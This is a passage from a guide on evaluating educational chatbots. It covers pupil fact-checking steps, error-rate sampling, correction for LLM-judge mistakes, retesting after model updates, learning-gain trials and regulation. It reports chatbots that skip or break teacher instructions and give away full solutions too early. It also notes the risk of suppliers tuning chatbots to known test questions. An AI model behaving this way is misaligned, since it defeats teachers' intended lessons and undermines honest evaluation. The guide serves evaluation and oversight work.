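2. Pick the claim that matters, which here is that elephants were first. An extra detail about the size of the mirror can wait.
3. Search for the question without the chatbot's wording. "First non-primate to recognise itself in a mirror" leaves the answer open, while "elephants mirror test" will mostly find pages about elephants.
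4. Open the textbook or a web page, not just an AI summary, and find the passage.
5. Compare the exact statement. Many pages say that elephants can recognise themselves in a mirror. That is true, but it doesn't make them the first. The dates settle it, because researchers reported the result for dolphins in 2001 and for elephants in 2006.

If the page doesn't answer the question, the pupil should try one more source, then leave the claim out or ask the teacher.

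No one has tested this routine as a whole, and the evidence for its steps is uneven.

| Step | Basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether there is a single answer | Reasoning | A mismatch says almost nothing about a request with many good answers |
| Pick the claim that matters | Advice | Learners who waited for an answer to seem wrong missed most errors, but no experiment tested a better way of choosing |
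| Search without the chatbot's wording | Mostly advice | Nahar and colleagues found that results for the question itself helped, but didn't compare them with results for the chatbot's answer |
| Open a page | Weak and mixed evidence | People who opened more links judged answers better in Huang and Hong's study, but not in the one by Yazan and colleagues |
| Compare the exact statement | Advice | People who searched still tended to believe minor errors |

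In Huang and Hong's study, opening more pages went with better judgement, with a correlation of 0.53. The study had only 15 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. More careful people may also open more pages and judge better, so making a careless pupil open pages might not help.

Advice to compare the exact statement is common. In *What students should check before trusting an AI answer* (2026), Mary McVee, a professor of literacy education, recommends opening the links a chatbot gives and checking whether they support its answer, because a working link can lead to a page with different information. Students still need an independent source to confirm the fact.

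Checking also takes time. In Huang and Hong's study, people took an average of 82 seconds to reach each verdict with search results, compared with 39 seconds without them. Pupils won't do that for every sentence, so a teacher might ask for one or two checked claims per piece of homework, with the page and sentence that settled each one.

A teacher can also test whether the routine works for a particular class. Before teaching it, the teacher prepares ten short answers, changes one fact in five of them, and gives them to the pupils to judge. A few weeks later, the pupils judge ten new answers of similar difficulty. The teacher counts the wrong answers they accept separately from the right answers they reject, because a pupil who doubted everything would catch all five errors.

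## Evaluating a chatbot before and during school use

People miss many of a chatbot's errors even when they search, so a school authority should measure how often a chatbot is wrong before it reaches classrooms. Developers can use the same procedure:

1. Collect a random sample of real requests from the teachers and pupils who will use the chatbot.
2. Sort them into single-answer, mixed and open-ended requests before reading any answers.
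3. Grade each type by its own method: check facts against nuggets or sources, and judge stories and activities with a rubric or by comparing pairs.
4. Have people regrade a random part of whatever a language model graded.
5. Compare each error rate with a limit chosen in advance, with lower limits for errors that could do more harm.
6. Repeat after every change to the model or its instructions.

### Collecting realistic requests

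Staff who try out a chatbot don't use it the way pupils do. For *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that college educators had built on the Playlab platform by writing instructions in ordinary language. In 741 of the conversations, educators were using their own chatbots, mostly to try them out. Another 900 were between 35 chatbots that educators had released and their intended users, mainly students.

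The educators typically stayed for 1.3 minutes and the users for 3.2. Users came back after a break of more than half an hour in 12% of conversations, compared with 3% for the educators. A test based on the educators' trials would therefore include few long or interrupted conversations, in which a chatbot has more chances to lose track of the task.

If the chatbot is already in use, the school can draw its sample from the logs, after removing names. For a new chatbot, a few classes can use it for some weeks under supervision. The sample should include the earlier messages in each conversation, because a question like "Can you make it easier?" is unclear without them.

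A few heavy users can dominate the logs. In the EduWild data, five chatbots accounted for 56% of the users' conversations. A school can sample the same number of requests from each teacher to estimate the error rate a typical teacher sees, or sample equally from all requests to estimate the error rate for a typical request. Either is reasonable, but the school should say which it chose.

### Why one overall score misleads

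Suppose a chatbot's answers match a source for 90% of single-answer requests and 30% of open-ended ones. Two schools use it for different work:

| | Single-answer requests | Open-ended requests | Overall match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 80% | 20% | 78% |
| School B | 40% | 60% | 54% |

School A's figure is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, and School B's is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%. Both schools use the same chatbot, but School B's teachers ask for more stories.

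A worse chatbot can get a higher score. If School A switched to a chatbot whose answers matched search results on only 80% of single-answer requests, its overall rate would be 70%, still above School B's 54%. The score can also fall at one school without any change in the chatbot. If School A's teachers started asking for stories as often as School B's teachers do, its rate would drop from 78% to 54%, and someone might wrongly blame a software update.

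The school should report the 90% separately and drop the 30%, since a story that matches no source can be perfectly good.

Averaging over several chatbots causes a similar problem, because it can hide that one chatbot is responsible for most of the failures. In the EduWild data, chatbots gave away the full solution too early in about 77 of the 900 conversations (8.6%). About 61 of those 77 came from one chatbot, which did so in about 54% of its 113 conversations. The other 34 chatbots did so in only about 2% of theirs. If an authority saw only the average, it might retrain every teacher when it needed to fix one chatbot.

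### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When an LLM judge looks for wrong answers, it misses some and flags some right ones. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it correctly leaves alone. The share of answers it flags is then:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

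Solving for the true error rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 12% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. For 1,000 answers, the numbers look like this:

| | Judge flags it | Judge doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
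| Wrong answers | 75 | 18 | 93 |
| Right answers | 45 | 862 | 907 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

More than a third of the flagged answers are right, and 18 wrong answers are not flagged. The correction fixes the overall rate but can't identify which individual answers are right or wrong.

The corrected error rate also depends heavily on the specificity, because most answers are right and even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose people regrade 100 right answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged five. The specificity is 0.95 in this sample, but its true value could be from about 0.89 to 0.98. The corrected error rate could then be from 1% to 13%, even if the other two numbers were exact. With 20 false alarms among 400 right answers, the range narrows to between 6% and 12%.

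People need to regrade some answers that the judge didn't flag, because those are the only place to find the errors it missed. A school might reasonably regrade 60 flagged answers and 60 others. With the judge in the table, it would find about 37 wrong answers in the first group and one in the second. It would be a mistake to conclude that the judge catches 37 of 38 errors, or 97%, because the second group stands for far more answers than the first. The safer calculation applies each group's error rate to its share of all answers:

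12% × 37/60 + 88% × 1/60 = about 8.9%

This estimate is close to the true 9.3%, and the school doesn't need to know the sensitivity or specificity to calculate it. But if the regraders had found two missed errors instead of one, the estimate would have been 10.3%, so regrading more of the unflagged answers is worthwhile.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity may also change with the chatbot. A newer model's mistakes may be harder to spot, and the judge would then miss more of them. The school should therefore measure both rates again when the model changes.

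Published studies often leave out the figures needed for this correction. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, and its labels agreed well with those two of the researchers settled on for 45 conversations (kappa of 0.85). That figure pools 29 kinds of failure. The judge found incorrect content in 10.1% of all conversations, so probably only four or five of the 45 contained any, too few to measure its sensitivity to factual errors. The researchers had also refined the failure definitions using the same 45 conversations, so agreement may be lower on new ones.

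### Setting limits and choosing a sample size

If a school checks 300 answers and finds no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). A quick rule is to divide three by the number of answers checked:

| Answers checked, with no errors found | Error rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
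| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule assumes that the graders notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors and find none in 300 answers, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.25%. If they notice every error and find three in 300 answers, the rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

The sample size therefore limits what a school can promise. If its teachers send 5,000 factual requests a month, a 1% error rate means 50 wrong answers a month, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors are. No standard sets these limits, but a school might start with something like this:

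| Kind of error | Example | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Could injure someone | Wrong advice about mixing chemicals in a practical | No acceptable rate |
| Could cost a pupil an exam or a place | Wrong exam date | 0.1% |
| Many pupils would learn it | Wrong date in a history handout | 1% |
| A teacher would notice it and lose a few minutes | An activity that needs materials the school doesn't have | 10% |

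No sample can show that dangerous errors never happen, so the school needs a rule instead of a test for the first row. It could have a science teacher approve every answer about chemicals, or block such requests. Sending pupils to the official timetable for exam dates takes less work than checking 3,000 answers.

### Failures that a source can't reveal

A teacher tells a tutoring chatbot to give hints, but when a pupil pastes in a homework problem, the chatbot replies with a complete and correct solution. Every claim would match a textbook, so a grader needs the teacher's instructions and the whole conversation to notice the failure.

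Liu and colleagues had both. They drew up a list of 29 kinds of failure, and their judge looked for each one in the 900 conversations:

| What the chatbot did | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher's instructions required | 53.8% |
| Didn't explain at the start what it could do | 33.4% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% |
| Asked several questions at once, most of which went unanswered | 21.1% |
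| Did something the teacher had forbidden | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Gave the full solution too early | 8.6% |
| Kept asking guiding questions when the student needed an answer | 5.7% |

A comparison with sources is designed to catch only one of these failures, incorrect content. The others vary in seriousness. A missing introduction may hardly matter to a student who has used the chatbot before, but a chatbot that writes a student's essay after the teacher has forbidden it defeats the purpose of the assignment.

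The list includes another failure of this kind, in which a chatbot has the teacher's rubric but grades an essay by general criteria. It might say that the essay has a clear introduction and varied sentences. Both comments could be true, and any writing guide would recommend these qualities. But if the rubric gives marks for using evidence from two historical sources, the comments don't tell the student how to earn those marks.

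The users were all adults in higher education, so the rates may differ in schools. How many steps the chatbot skips also depends on the teacher's instructions. A teacher who asks for a greeting, a check of prior knowledge, three practice questions and a summary gives the chatbot more steps to skip than one who asks it to answer questions about the syllabus.

Even a chatbot that a teacher has set up often fails to do what the teacher wanted. In the study by Riahi and colleagues, teachers had about an hour to set up and test their chatbots. They mostly used the "purpose" box for learning goals and content, and the "rules" box for how the chatbot should teach. Of the 27 chatbots, 22 kept to the character the teacher had given them but only 16 kept to their purpose, so a chatbot can sound right while doing the wrong job. Teachers could also switch between six language models at any time, which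 means a test of one version of a chatbot might not apply to the next.

To look for these failures, a tester can write a few short scripts and run them on every chatbot a school plans to use:

| The tester does this | A good chatbot does this |
|---|---|
| Pastes a homework problem and asks for the answer, then asks again in different words | Keeps giving hints, if those are the teacher's instructions |
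| Submits an essay that reads well but misses the rubric's main criterion | Points out the missing criterion |
| Gives a wrong answer, such as 7 × 8 = 54 | Notices the mistake |
| Writes "I still don't get it" | Tries a different explanation |
| Asks when the assignment is due | Answers, or says where to look, without a guiding question |

The last script matters because a chatbot that never gives a direct answer can be as unhelpful as one that always does. A tester should run each script several times, since the replies will vary.

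### Checking a tutor that uses course materials

Many schools give a chatbot their own textbooks and lesson notes to answer from. CourseChat, the business school tutor that Shapiro and Lindemann built, works this way, and they treat three parts of the process as separate checks. The examples in this table are invented:

| Check | Example of a failure | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Source selection: did the system find the right passage? | A question about net present value brings up a page on net profit | The search |
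| Citation: does the link lead to that passage in the current materials? | The link leads to a page from last year's edition | The stored materials |
| Fidelity: does the explanation say what the passage says? | The passage says that holding cash can help a firm, and the answer says that it always does | The model or its instructions |

An answer can contain real, current quotations and still be wrong. Shapiro and Lindemann tested a larger model on 12 prepared cases and required it to quote its sources exactly. Software confirmed that the quotations were real and current. Nine answers passed, but one of them contained a materially wrong claim. The software withheld the other three, including one to a question that the materials could have answered.

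CourseChat also shows students a relevance score for each passage. The score measures how well the passage fits the question, not how likely the answer is to be right, and the interface explains the difference. Schools should look for the same explanation in other products, because a pupil could easily read "92% relevant" as "92% correct".

*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (Wright, 2027) also suggests that finding the right passage isn't enough. Wright gave Claude Opus 5 the materials of a machine learning course in two forms and asked it 59 questions. In one version, software searched the materials and gave Claude the five passages most similar to each question. In the other, Claude read a small wiki of linked pages that a language model had written from the materials in advance. GPT-5 mini then judged whether every claim in each answer came from the text Claude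 had been given.

By that standard, 98% of the answers from the wiki were grounded in the course material, compared with 81% of those from the search. The gap was larger for the 14 questions that connected several topics (100% against 64%). The search failed to find the right page for only two of the 11 ungrounded answers. For the other nine, it found relevant passages, but the model added details that they didn't support.

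Wright concludes that short extracts may lead a model to fill in the missing context. But the test was uneven, as Wright acknowledges, because the wiki version received the same pages for every question and those pages covered every topic tested, so it had no search that could fail. It also had more text to draw on, so a true detail might have counted as grounded for the wiki version but ungrounded for the other. Each system answered each question only once, and no students took part.

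A grounded answer repeats any mistakes in the course material, and an ungrounded one can be true, so neither percentage measures accuracy. The average quality scores were much closer together than the grounding rates, at 9.95 and 9.05 out of 10.

### Testing again after a change

Schools can't assume that a newer model will be better at everything. Shapiro and Lindemann compared a larger model with their existing one on 12 cases. The larger model did better on five and worse on three, with three ties and one mixed result. Despite the better count, they rejected the larger model, partly because it made a new factual error.

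Quick automatic checks can miss such problems. In a separate comparison, Shapiro and Lindemann asked eight models 12 test questions each and checked the answers for keywords and citations. Six models passed all 12 checks, including some that took two or three times as long to answer as the existing model. The other two failed every check because they returned empty replies, which resulted from how the software handled them. Such a test is good at finding a broken system, but it can't show which working system gives the best answers.

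A change to the software around a model can also matter as much as a new model. CourseChat often lost the topic when a student asked a follow-up such as "Can you show me that with numbers?" After a change to how it interpreted follow-ups, using the same language model, it kept the right topic for 90–100% of them in five courses, compared with 23–40% before. The earlier figures come from testing only the part that identifies the topic, not the whole tutor.

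Fixing one failure can make another more common. Liu and colleagues wrote extra instructions to prevent six of the most frequent failures and tested them with 200 American college students, who played each chatbot's intended users. The average number of these failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49, and the share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%. But the share in which the chatbot gave away the full solution rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With only 100 conversations in each group, that increase could be due to chance, though a real increase would make sense because a chatbot instructed to ask fewer questions may give the answer sooner.

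After each change to the chatbot, a school should run the old and new versions on the same requests and count how many answers got better and how many got worse. If each version gets 12 of 300 answers wrong but they share only four of those errors, the new version has the same error rate but makes eight mistakes the old one didn't. Teachers who had learned to watch for the old mistakes won't expect the new ones. The school should also add some recent requests each time and keep the test questions private so that a supplier can't adjust the chatbot to them.

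Suppliers sometimes update a chatbot without asking the school. Six weeks into a recent nine-week trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model behind its Gemini app, following its normal schedule. A contract can require the supplier to announce such changes in advance. If it doesn't, the school can test the chatbot with a short set of questions every month.

### Accurate answers and learning gains

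Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) is the main report on that trial, which measured what students learned. The trial included 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that is meant to lead students to an answer by asking questions. The other classes had their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training.

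In the Guided Learning classes, students used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked with the chatbot in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

Students in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher at the end, after adjusting for their earlier scores (p = 0.029). That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more, and the benefit seems to have been limited to the older classes, with an estimated effect of about +0.35 in grade 8 and −0.08 in grade 7.

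The researchers classified Gemini's messages by teaching method and found that 76.4% asked guiding questions and 2.1% gave direct solutions, but they didn't report what share contained mistakes. Comparing the messages with search results wouldn't have told them much about accuracy, because a message such as "What do you get if you multiply both sides by 3?" contains no claim that a source could confirm.

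A chatbot can make some mistakes and still raise test scores, if students practise more with it or if their teachers correct the mistakes in the discussion afterwards. The gain in this trial came from the whole arrangement, including the teachers' preparation and the work in pairs. Google and Fab AI say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. A school that bought the app without changing its lessons may not get the same result.

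Correct answers can also leave students worse off. Shapiro and Lindemann describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in secondary school mathematics. Students with a largely unrestricted AI assistant did better during practice, but then did worse on an exam without help than students who had never had AI. A version with teacher-designed safeguards mostly avoided this harm but didn't clearly improve exam results. Checking the assistant's accuracy would not have revealed the harm, because it came from students relying on the assistant's help.

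A school that wants to know whether a chatbot's answers are accurate and whether pupils learn from using it has to measure each separately. It can grade a sample of the answers for errors, and it can give pupils a test without the chatbot, ideally comparing classes that used it with classes that didn't.

### What official rules require

England's Department for Education first published its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2025), on 22 January 2025 and expanded them on 19 January 2026. They are guidance mainly for developers and suppliers, though schools can use them to compare products. They don't set a maximum error rate or the number of answers to test.

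*Generative AI* calls for "sufficient testing with a diverse and realistic range of potential users and use cases". It also says that developers should test new versions for safety before releasing them, and that a product should consistently perform as intended. Suppliers should support any claims about a product with "robust and transparent evidence". If a supplier advertises 95% accuracy, a school can therefore ask which requests it tested, who graded the answers and which version of the model produced them.

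The 2026 update added standards on pupils' thinking and on manipulation. By default, products for learners should start with hints and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. They also shouldn't express unjustified confidence. A test that only matches answers with sources would miss a breach of either rule, but the scripts for pasted homework would catch full solutions given too early. Under the standards, these products should also record prompts and responses, which a school could request when it needs a sample.

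The government may make some requirements stricter. According to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), the department announced proposals on 10 November 2026 that would require educational technology products, including AI tutors, to meet safety standards.

The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy requirements only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned or watch for cheating in exams. Their developers must test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. The Act doesn't set a number. A chatbot that grades pupils' essays would probably count as high-risk, but one that only explains nouns or writes stories probably wouldn't.

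The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. A school in the EU should ask its supplier which date now applies and whether the supplier considers the product high-risk.
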